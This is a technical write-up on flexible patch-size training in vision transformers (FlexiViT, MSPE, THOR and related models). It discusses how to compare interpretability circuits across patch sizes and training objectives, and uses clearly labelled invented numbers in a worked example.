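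The starting weights had an even larger effect on the student's internal activations. With 8-pixel patches, the CKA similarity between student and teacher was 0.89 when the student started from the teacher's weights and 0.50 when it started from random ones. The first student chose the teacher's top label on 84.4% of images, and the second on 73.1%. With 48-pixel patches, both students agreed with the teacher on about 56% of images, but the one that started from the teacher's weights still had the higher CKA similarity (0.65 against 0.41).

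This suggests a way to compare a fixed model with a flexible one. If training changes the weights only moderately, head 5 in block 3 of the student may still do what it did in the teacher, and a researcher could compare the two models' circuits without first pairing their heads. CKA does not examine individual heads, so the researcher would have to check that each head still has the same function, for example by comparing its attention in both models on the same images at patch size 8.

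### Patch sizes outside the training range

FlexiViT does not generalize reliably to patch sizes it was not trained on. Beyer and colleagues tested it with patches smaller than 8 pixels and found that accuracy slowly declined, although standard models usually improve with smaller patches.

Dehghan and colleagues found a similar weakness on 28-pixel medical images. They fine-tuned two FlexiViT models and four others separately for each patch size from 1 to 28. FlexiViT's accuracy varied least with patch size. On abdominal CT images, accuracy at the best and worst patch sizes differed by 7.9 points for the Small version and 5.6 for the Base version, compared with 11.4 to 25.2 points for the other models. But FlexiViT's best scores, 71.8% and 70.3%, were lower than those of the other models, which ranged from 75.6% to 77.3%. The same was true for brain vessel scans.

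Dehghan and colleagues suggest that this is because patches of 1 to 7 pixels lie below FlexiViT's training range. The number of tokens is a less likely cause. With 1-pixel patches, a 28-pixel CT image gives 784 tokens, which is within the range FlexiViT saw in training. With 14-pixel patches it gives only four, well below that range, yet the two FlexiViT models scored 67.9% and 69.7%, close to the ordinary vision transformers' 69.7% and 70.7%. The resized filters therefore seem to be a bigger problem than an unfamiliar token grid. These results also do not test one set of weights at several sizes, because the study fine-tuned a separate model for each patch size.

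### MSPE and Overtone

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *MSPE*, adapted an ordinary pretrained B/16 model to images of different sizes by training only its patch embedding. They froze the rest of the network. MSPE learns several sets of filters, each for a range of image sizes, and uses PI-resize within each range. It scales the patch with the image, so a 14 by 14 grid stays 14 by 14. The training took five epochs. On ImageNet, MSPE did much better than PI-resize alone on small images:

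| Image size | Patch size | PI-resize alone | MSPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 | 2 | 14.86% | 56.41% |
| 56 | 4 | 63.44% | 77.94% |
| 112 | 8 | 80.24% | 83.75% |
| 224 | 16 | 85.10% | 85.10% |
| 448 | 32 | 85.11% | 85.11% |

Liu and colleagues label the first set of results "FlexiViT", but these results appear to come from the ordinary model with PI-resized filters, since the accuracy at 224 pixels is identical to the original model's. The comparison therefore provides little evidence about a model trained with random patch sizes.

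MSPE trains its filters to produce correct labels rather than to reproduce the original tokens. On 56-pixel images, it was more accurate than PI-resizing, even though its tokens were less similar to those from 224-pixel images. So a resizing method that preserves tokens better does not necessarily preserve behaviour better. A frozen network can produce the right label from altered tokens, and it might use different circuit edges to do so.

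Mukhopadhyay, McCabe and colleagues (2025), in *Overtone*, applied random patch sizes to models that simulate physical systems such as turbulent gas. The model predicts the next state of the system, then uses its own prediction as input for the following step. With a fixed patch size, errors at the patch boundaries fall in the same places every time and build up into a visible grid. In a simplified form, the error at a spatial frequency ω follows

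e(n+1, ω) = λ(ω) × e(n, ω) + a(n, ω)

where λ carries the old error forward and a is the new error from step n. With patches of side k, the new errors concentrate at multiples of the frequency 1/k. Overtone cycles through patch sizes of 4, 8 and 16, which spreads the errors over more frequencies. Its long predictions had up to 40% less error than those of a model with fixed 16-pixel patches.

Mukhopadhyay and colleagues acknowledge that part of that gain comes from using finer patches in two of every three steps. They also report that one flexible model matched or beat fixed models at each patch size, but it received as much training compute as the three fixed models together. Still, the grid of errors in the fixed models is direct evidence that patch boundaries affect what a model computes. Some features or edges may exist mainly to handle those boundaries, and these would be poor candidates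 for matching across patch sizes.

Random patch sizes also work with other training objectives. Beyer and colleagues trained a CLIP-style model with them, and *THOR* (2026) uses them with masked reconstruction of satellite data. But *StretchySnake* (2025) tested several flexible training methods on a video model that is not a transformer, and found that keeping the number of tokens constant worked better than FlexiViT-style training, even when both used the same patch sizes at test time.

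### Activations at different patch sizes

Beyer and colleagues used CKA to test whether FlexiViT processes an image in similar ways at different patch sizes. The patch features were similar across token grids from the first layer until the MLP of block 6, where they diverged. They became similar again only in the final block. The class token stayed aligned across grids throughout.

The introduction to the same paper gives a different impression, that representations are often similar "especially in the deeper layers". That fits the class token and the final block but not the patch features in most of the second half of the network. The detailed analysis is more reliable, but it presents the CKA results as a two-dimensional map that puts similar layers near each other, which does not show how large the divergence is.

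Outlier tokens might contribute to the divergence, since in CLIP L/14 they also appear about halfway through the network. If FlexiViT has such tokens and they fall on different parts of the image at different patch sizes, they could lower the CKA score even if the other tokens agree. Recomputing CKA without the highest-norm tokens would test this.

Individual tokens also correspond across grids to some extent. Beyer and colleagues compared the token at the centre of the image at one patch size with every token at other sizes, and found that the most similar tokens were at the same location. But they averaged the similarities over many images, and tokens at the same location also have similar position embeddings. Comparing the central token with tokens from a different image would show how much of the similarity comes from position alone.

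Other results suggest that FlexiViT uses different information at different patch sizes. Beyer and colleagues mapped which areas of an image contributed to a label through the attention layers. With smaller patches, the relevant areas became smaller and more numerous. In one photograph, the most relevant areas for "fork" differed between 48-pixel and 8-pixel patches. These maps come from a few examples, but FlexiViT's predictions also changed with patch size. It predicted the same label with 48-pixel and 40-pixel patches for only 67.4% of ImageNet-21k images.

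FlexiViT's reliance on texture also varies with patch size. Beyer and colleagues tested it on images that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another. With larger patches, it chose the shape more often relative to the texture, mainly because it became worse at recognising textures. At 16 and 30 pixels, its preference was close to that of B/16 and B/30. FlexiViT therefore seems to reproduce some effects of patch size seen in separately trained models, which makes it a more plausible stand-in for them.

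### Comparing circuits within one flexible model

In a flexible model, head 5 in block 3 has the same weights at every patch size, so each edge in the graph that Żukowska and colleagues search always connects the same two components. Researchers can therefore compare circuits edge by edge, without an assignment step or the errors it introduces.

No published study appears to have done this. Żukowska and colleagues come closest, but they study each model at a single patch size. A lack of models is not the obstacle, since Hugging Face's *Model card for flexivit_base.300ep_in1k* describes a public FlexiViT-B with 86.6 million parameters, trained on ImageNet-1k.

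Patch sizes of 8 and 16 pixels would be a good first pair for comparing circuits in FlexiViT. Each 16-pixel patch covers exactly four 8-pixel patches, and the model is about equally accurate at both sizes. Beyer and colleagues report ImageNet accuracies of 85.1% and 84.5% for a FlexiViT-B trained for 300 epochs. The fixed B/8 and B/32 models differ by 6.5 points, so unequal accuracy would be a much bigger problem when comparing them. FlexiViT's accuracy is only 73.4% at 48 pixels, so a circuit found at that size would be harder to compare with the others.

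The experiment could run 20 searches for "zebra" at each patch size, each with a different set of photographs. The similarity between circuits from the same patch size would set the noise ceiling. If circuits from different patch sizes are clearly less similar than this, patch size has changed which edges the search selects. The method of replacing activations should stay the same throughout, because *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) notes that this choice alone can produce different circuits for the same model and task.

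A model may use different circuits at different patch sizes even though its weights are shared, because a finer grid changes the input to every head. *Same Task, Different Circuits* (2025) gives a more extreme example from models that accept both text and images. In one such model, the pattern of which components mattered at which positions differed between counting items in a text and counting objects in a picture. Text and pictures differ far more than two ways of dividing one photograph into patches, so this result shows only that one set of weights can support different circuits.

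The CKA results suggest where to look for circuit differences in FlexiViT. If the edges follow the same pattern as the patch features, circuits at different patch sizes should agree most in the first half of the network and least between block 6 and the final block. The edges may not follow that pattern, because different edges can produce similar features.

One fine-tuning result also gives some reason to expect agreement across patch sizes. Beyer and colleagues fine-tuned FlexiViT on ImageNet-1k with 30-pixel patches only. Its accuracy was then 81.8% with 30-pixel patches and 85.3% with 10-pixel patches. A fixed B/30 model fine-tuned and tested in the same way fell from 82.4% to 66.7%. FlexiViT's training at one patch size therefore carried over to another. This might require little more than a class token that means the same thing at both sizes, so the result does not show whether the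 steps that produce the token are the same.

If the circuits do differ, a variant of FlexiViT could help explain why. Beyer and colleagues trained a model whose patches are always 32 pixels wide but overlap by different amounts, which changes the number of tokens but not how much of the image each one covers. It was almost as accurate as FlexiViT, at 51.0% against 51.3% on a 15 by 15 grid. A circuit difference that appears in both models would probably come from the number or spacing of tokens, while one that appears only in FlexiViT would more likely come from patch size.

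If FlexiViT used different circuits at different patch sizes, that would show that patch size can change a circuit even when the weights are identical, so we should expect at least as much difference between separately trained B/8 and B/16 models. If the circuits matched, that would show only that one circuit can work for both grids. Separately trained models might still differ, because training with random patch sizes favors solutions that work at every size, while training only on 8-pixel patches does not.

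## Holding patch size fixed when comparing training objectives

To test whether MAE and CLIP models recognise zebras with the same circuit, a researcher needs to rule out patch size as the cause of any difference. The table compares four ways to do this, assuming four objectives and, for newly trained models, three random seeds per setting. Compute is measured in B/16 training runs.

| Design | Training runs | Compute | What it controls | What it leaves open |
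|---|---|---|---|---|
| One patch size and resolution for all models | 12 | 12 | token grid and pixels per patch | whether the result holds at other patch sizes |
| Every objective at patch sizes 8, 16 and 32 | 36 | 68 | patch size, including effects that differ by objective | how to pair heads across 36 models |
| One flexible model per objective | 12 | 23 | patch size, with shared weights | whether flexible training changes the circuits |
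| Existing checkpoints on a common grid | 0 | 0 | number of tokens and the area each covers | pixels per patch, training data, variation between seeds |

The compute figures are based on the per-image compute that Beyer and colleagues give for B/8 and B/32, which implies about 35 GFLOPs for B/16. In the crossed design, which trains every objective at every patch size, the B/8 runs take 78% of the compute. A flexible run that draws the three patch sizes equally often uses the average compute of the three fixed-size runs, but it trains on only a third of its images at each size. If it needs as many images at each size as a fixed model does, it saves no compute over training the three fixed models.

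Comparing Base models at a single patch size may not require training new ones. Walmer and colleagues' six B/16 models share a patch size, resolution and model size, but CLIP was trained on different data from the others, and there is only one checkpoint per objective.

*Handwritten Text Recognition Lives in the High-Pixel Variance Subspace* (2026) controls more by training its own models. It uses the same vision transformer, with 256 patches per image, for masked-image modelling, JEPA (which predicts representations of hidden parts instead of their pixels) and SigLIP. However, the SigLIP version has a higher peak learning rate than the masked-image version and also learns from a transcript of each line of handwriting. SigLIP training requires paired text, so no design could equalise the data completely.

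### Patch size means something different under each objective

Patch size determines how the model receives the image. Under some objectives, it also determines what the model has to predict. For 224-pixel images and patch sizes of 8, 16 and 32 pixels, the differences are:

| Objective | Patches the encoder processes in training (8 / 16 / 32) | What training asks for (8 / 16 / 32) |
|---|---|---|
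| MAE | 196 / 49 / 12 | 192 / 768 / 3,072 pixel values per hidden patch |
| BEiT | 784 / 196 / 49 | one code for each of about 314 / 78 / 20 hidden patches |
| DINO, large crops | 784 / 196 / 49 | the teacher's summary of another crop |
| DINO, small crops | 144 / 36 / 9 | the teacher's summary of another crop |
| CLIP | 784 / 196 / 49 | one match between image and caption |

MAE hides three quarters of the image at every patch size, but larger patches leave wider gaps. The centre of a hidden patch is 4 pixels from the patch's edge when patches are 8 pixels wide, and 16 pixels away when they are 32 pixels wide. A model can often fill small gaps by continuing nearby colours and lines, but it probably has to rely more on what objects look like to fill large ones. An MAE B/32 model might therefore develop a circuit for recognising animals that would be less useful in an MAE B/8 model.

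MAE also creates a mismatch between training and analysis. Its encoder processes only the visible patches, so an MAE B/16 model trains on 49 patches at a time, but its heads receive 196 when a researcher shows it a whole image. A supervised B/16 model trains on all 196. Even with the same image and patch size, then, MAE's heads are further from their training conditions, and attention dilution could account for some of the difference between the two models. Running MAE on a random quarter of the patches as well as on whole images would show how much its attention changes.

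In BEiT, each target is one of 8,192 codes, or 13 bits. That code describes 64 pixels in a B/8 model and 1,024 in a B/32 model. The tokenizer has to supply one code per patch, so changing the patch size also means changing how it produces the codes. The researcher could train a new tokenizer, which changes the set of codes, or give the old one a resized image, in which objects have an unfamiliar size.

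DINO's small crops are 96 pixels wide, so every DINO model trains on two token grids. For B/32, the smaller grid is only 3 by 3, which leaves little spatial detail for attention to use. CLIP is simpler in this respect because its target, the caption, stays the same at every patch size, though a coarser grid may make the right caption harder to identify.

Fixing the patch size at 16 pixels therefore gives the models the same input, but it also limits the comparison to one version of the MAE and BEiT tasks. If CLIP B/16 has a circuit that MAE B/16 lacks, that finding applies only to MAE with 16-pixel patches. Extending it to MAE in general requires testing other patch sizes, using either separate models or one that accepts several sizes.

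### Flexible training with MAE

*THOR*, the satellite model released in January 2026, adapts MAE to random patch sizes. Cutting the target image into patches of a new size is easy, but the decoder's last layer normally produces a fixed number of pixel values. *THOR* resizes that layer's weights by bilinear interpolation, so the new prediction is B times the old one, where B is the matrix that resizes a patch.

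Resizing also changes how much different errors count. If a prediction for the two-pixel patch in the PI-resize example is too bright by 1 at both pixels, enlarging the patch to four pixels raises the sum of squared errors from 2 to 4. If the prediction is too bright by 1 at one pixel and too dark by 1 at the other, the sum rises only from 2 to 2.5. Without a correction, training on larger patches would give overall brightness more weight relative to contrast.

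*THOR* corrects this by multiplying the resized error by the pseudoinverse B⁺ before squaring it:

‖B⁺(Bx − B × prediction)‖² = ‖x − prediction‖²

In the example, both errors return to 2. *THOR* says this keeps the learning signal consistent across all patch sizes, but the equality requires B⁺B to be the identity matrix. That holds when the patch grows, but not in general when it shrinks, because shrinking can erase fine detail that B⁺ cannot recover.

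As with PI-resize, the equality holds only for a resized copy of the same patch, not for a larger patch cut from the same image. Rescaling therefore keeps the loss on a common scale but does not make the task equally difficult at every patch size.

*THOR* does not isolate the effect of MAE either, because it adds losses for matching patches with similar land cover, predicting maps and predicting climate variables. Its main ablations vary the patch size and the satellite sensors, so they do not show what the rescaled loss contributes.

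*THOR* draws patch sizes from 4 to 32 pixels and image sizes from 32 to 1,024 pixels, but allows about 1,296 tokens in total. A square image 1,024 pixels wide fits this limit only with patches of at least 29 pixels, so the largest images always have large patches. A circuit study could avoid this link by keeping image size constant, as FlexiViT does.

*THOR* also shows that the performance of one set of weights can vary greatly with patch size. On a flood-mapping task with the token count held fixed, the model's overlap score rose from 61.9 with 16-pixel patches to 81.1 with 4-pixel patches. A comparison of circuits from those two settings would therefore involve a difference in accuracy as well as patch size.

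### Flexible training with CLIP and DINO

CLIP-style training needs fewer changes, because its loss uses one summary vector per image. Beyer and colleagues trained an image network with random patch sizes and an ordinary text network together, both from scratch. The caption vectors matched the image vectors well across a wide range of patch sizes. This training rewards image vectors that keep the same meaning at every patch size, so circuits in a flexible CLIP model may be most similar across patch sizes near the output.

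Another approach keeps the patch size fixed and varies the image size. In *Patch n' Pack*, Dehghani, Mustafa and colleagues (2023) trained NaViT on images of many sizes while preserving their aspect ratios. NaViT puts patches from several images into one sequence and blocks attention between different images. Among B/16 models trained with equal compute, those trained on varied resolutions matched or beat those trained at a single resolution, even when tested at that resolution.

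Dehghani and colleagues trained some NaViT models with supervised labels and others with image–text matching. Comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the training objective, because the supervised models learned from the JFT-4B dataset and the image–text models from WebLI. Varying the resolution also varies the amount of detail in the image.

*SigLIP 2* (2025) compares one flexible model, called NaFlex, with separate checkpoints for each sequence length. The Base version of NaFlex labels 78.5% of ImageNet images correctly with 230 tokens. The fixed checkpoints reach 78.2% with 196 tokens and 79.1% with 256, so flexibility seems to reduce accuracy only slightly in this range. The input shapes also differ, because the fixed checkpoints take square images and NaFlex approximately preserves each image's proportions. *SigLIP 2* adds captioning and self-supervised losses to its image–text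 training, so it doesn't represent a purely CLIP-style objective well.

DINO varies the number of tokens by using crops of 224 and 96 pixels, but its patch size is fixed. A flexible version could use patch sizes of 8, 16 and 32 pixels, since all three divide both crop sizes. The researcher would have to decide whether the student and teacher use the same patch size at each step. If the teacher has 8-pixel patches and the student has 32-pixel ones, the student learns to produce the same summary at both sizes, which adds a new goal to DINO's training. Using the same size for both stays closer to the original objective.

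### Bringing existing checkpoints to a common grid

Large models often cannot share a patch size without retraining. In Walmer and colleagues' collection, the Large CLIP model has 14-pixel patches, while the Large supervised, MAE and BEiT models have 16-pixel patches. Using 224-pixel images for CLIP and 256-pixel images for the others gives every model a 16 by 16 grid. If the images show exactly the same scene, each token covers the same part of it in every model, and researchers can compare region-pooled attention token by token.

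Suppose both models trained on 224-pixel images with learned position tables. Several differences remain:

| | 14-pixel patches, 224-pixel image | 16-pixel patches, 256-pixel image |
|---|---|---|
| Token grid | 16 × 16 | 16 × 16 |
| Pixels per patch | 196 | 256 |
| Pixels in the image | 50,176 | 65,536 |
| Original position table | 16 × 16 | 14 × 14, needs enlarging |
| Patches compared with training at 224 pixels | the same | 31% more |
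| Width of a stripe covering 1/28 of the scene | 8 pixels | 9.1 pixels |

The additional patches slightly dilute attention. If a head in the model with 16-pixel patches gives half its attention to the class token at 224 pixels, that share would fall to about 43% at 256 pixels if the attention scores stayed the same. A model trained at 256 pixels would have its usual number of patches at that resolution and need no position interpolation, so training resolution matters as well as patch size.

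Image preparation can also cause a mismatch. A common procedure for 224-pixel models shrinks the photograph's shorter side to 256 pixels and keeps the central 224-pixel square. Giving the other model the uncropped 256-pixel square would show it more of the scene. Resizing a single crop of the original photograph to both sizes avoids this difference.

Reducing the CLIP images to 196 pixels allows a second comparison, in which both models have a 14 by 14 grid and the 16-pixel model runs at its training resolution. This time CLIP needs an interpolated position table and receives fewer patches than usual. A circuit difference that appears on both common grids is less likely to come from running one particular model away from its training resolution.

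One could also use PI-resize to convert the CLIP model's filters from 14 to 16 pixels, so that both models read the same 256-pixel image. The algebra suggests that this would achieve less than it seems to. If B enlarges a 14-pixel patch to 16 pixels and ω is an original filter, the resized filter's response to a new patch y is

⟨y, B(BᵀB)⁻¹ω⟩ = ⟨B⁺y, ω⟩

This is the response of the original filter after B⁺ shrinks the patch back to 14 pixels. The converted model receives 256 values per colour channel but uses only 196 combinations of them. If y is an enlarged version of an old patch, the network computes exactly what it did before.

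This result is derived, not tested on 14-pixel models. In the nearest test, Beyer and colleagues enlarged a B/8 model, which lost almost no accuracy. Enlarging a whole image from 224 to 256 pixels would also mix some pixels across patch boundaries, so the tokens would match only approximately. Even if the conversion were perfect, the CLIP model would still have the circuits it learned with 14-pixel patches.

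### Training with a constant number of tokens

A model could instead learn to handle different numbers of pixels on the same token grid. *StretchySnake* tested this idea on VideoMamba, a video model that reads tokens in order and maintains a running summary instead of using attention. It compared five ways to vary the input during training:

| Training method | Frame width | Patch size | Patches per frame |
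|---|---|---|---|
| Vary only the number of frames | 224 | 16 | 196 |
| Constant patch size | 96 to 384 | 16 | varies |
| Constant token count | 96 to 384 | changes with the frame | 196 |
| FlexiViT-style | 240 | 8 to 48 | varies |
| Vary everything | 96 to 384 | 12 to 48 | varies |

All five methods varied the number of frames. The test retrieved the most similar training video and checked whether it showed the same action. With 224-pixel frames and 16-pixel patches, the constant-token model beat the FlexiViT-style model by 0.2 to 4.3 points across four datasets. With 96-pixel frames and 7-pixel patches, it led by 2.6 to 6.8 points. The FlexiViT-style model had not trained on such small frames or patches, which probably explains part of the larger gap.

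These results may not carry over to vision transformers. *StretchySnake* applied the same constant-token training to three video transformers. TimeSformer did not improve and sometimes got worse, UniFormer improved only at very low and very high resolutions, and MViT gained 4 to 10 points on average.

If it worked for image transformers, constant-token training would suit comparing 14-pixel with 16-pixel patches on a 16 by 16 grid. The model would learn to accept different numbers of pixels per patch, and its position table would never need resizing. This training would not help compare B/8 with B/32 on the same photograph, because that comparison changes the number of tokens.

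### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose a researcher trains supervised, CLIP, DINO and MAE models with patch sizes of 8, 16 and 32 pixels, using three seeds for each combination. That requires 4 × 3 × 3 = 36 runs. Flexible training would require 4 × 3 = 12 runs, because each model covers all three patch sizes.

Searching for a "zebra" circuit requires a zebra score from every model, but DINO and MAE have no label output. A researcher could train the same kind of simple classifier on each frozen network, using the same labelled images and the average of the final patch tokens. If the supervised model kept its original classifier and CLIP used captions, the circuits might differ because the zebra scores were produced in different ways.

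The next step is to pair heads between models and compute the Jaccard similarity of their circuits. All the values below are invented:

| Circuits compared | Patch 8 | Patch 16 | Patch 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model, new search images | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| Same objective, different seeds | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| CLIP and DINO | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.29 |
| MAE and supervised | 0.45 | 0.33 | 0.21 |

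Repeated searches in one model set the noise ceiling, which is about 0.7 here. Changing the seed lowers similarity by about 0.2, even with the same objective, data and patch size, so the similarity between seeds is the right baseline for judging objectives. The similarity between CLIP and DINO B/16 is 0.39 below the noise ceiling, but only 0.19 below the similarity between models that differ only in seed.

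The gap between CLIP and DINO is 0.19 at all three patch sizes, so these numbers would support a general claim that the two use different circuits for zebras. The gap between MAE and supervised models grows with patch size, from 0.07 to 0.17 to 0.27, so a claim about them would have to specify the patch size. A researcher who trained only B/8 models might conclude that the objective hardly matters, while one who trained only B/32 models would find a large effect.

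The effect of patch size can be measured against the same baseline, the similarity between circuits from different seeds at one patch size. Suppose this baseline averages 0.50 under either objective, while B/8 and B/32 circuits have a similarity of 0.45 under CLIP and 0.25 under MAE. Changing patch size then lowers similarity by 0.05 under CLIP and 0.25 under MAE. The larger drop under MAE would be consistent with the fact that patch size changes what MAE has to predict.

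Three seeds per training objective give limited evidence at any single patch size. If CLIP and DINO had the same kinds of circuits, their labels would be interchangeable. Six B/16 models can be split into two groups of three in ten ways, so the true grouping would show the largest gap by chance one time in ten. With three independent sets of models, one for each patch size, there are 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 combinations of groupings, and the true combination would show the largest gap by chance one time in 1,000.

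The flexible design lacks this benefit because testing one model at three patch sizes gives three related measurements, not three independent models. Comparing two objectives still involves only six models and ten possible groupings. Five seeds per objective would give 126 groupings and require 20 flexible runs, still fewer than 36. Flexible models are therefore more efficient for measuring how patch size changes a circuit than for showing that two objectives produce different circuits.

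Before attributing a difference between circuits to the training objective, the researcher should also check that the models have similar accuracy and that their circuits are equally faithful and have similar numbers of edges. The models should be trained on the same images wherever the objectives allow it. Public checkpoints usually don't include copies of the same model trained with different seeds, so the researcher usually can't use them to measure how much circuits vary by seed alone.

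### Checking whether flexible training changes the circuits

Flexible training could make models trained with different objectives look more alike than they normally are. It favors components that work at every patch size, and these may be similar under CLIP and DINO even if ordinary CLIP and DINO models use different circuits. It could also affect one objective more than another, since random patch sizes change MAE's prediction task but not CLIP's captions.

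The control is to train a fixed B/16 model for each objective, using the same data and the same three seeds. The researcher then runs the flexible models with 16-pixel patches and compares the two sets. These values are also invented:

| Circuits compared at patch size 16 | Fixed models | Flexible models |
|---|---|---|
| Same objective, different seeds | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| CLIP and DINO | 0.31 | 0.41 |
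| Gap due to objective | 0.19 | 0.12 |

Here flexible training shrinks the gap between CLIP and DINO by about a third, so a researcher who compared only the flexible models would underestimate how much the two objectives differ under ordinary training. If flexible training removed the gap entirely, a researcher without the fixed controls might wrongly conclude that CLIP and DINO normally share a circuit.

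Comparing fixed and flexible models trained with the same objective also helps. If their circuits are as similar as those of two fixed models with different seeds, there is no evidence that flexible training has changed the circuits at this patch size. If they are less similar, the comparison of objectives may still be sound, provided the gap between objectives is the same in the fixed models as in the flexible ones.

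Adding twelve B/16 controls raises the compute for the flexible design from 23 to 35 units, about half of what the crossed design needs. Controls at one patch size would not show whether flexible training has a different effect on MAE when the patches are large. A B/32 run uses a quarter as much compute as a B/16 run, so twelve more controls at that size would add three units.
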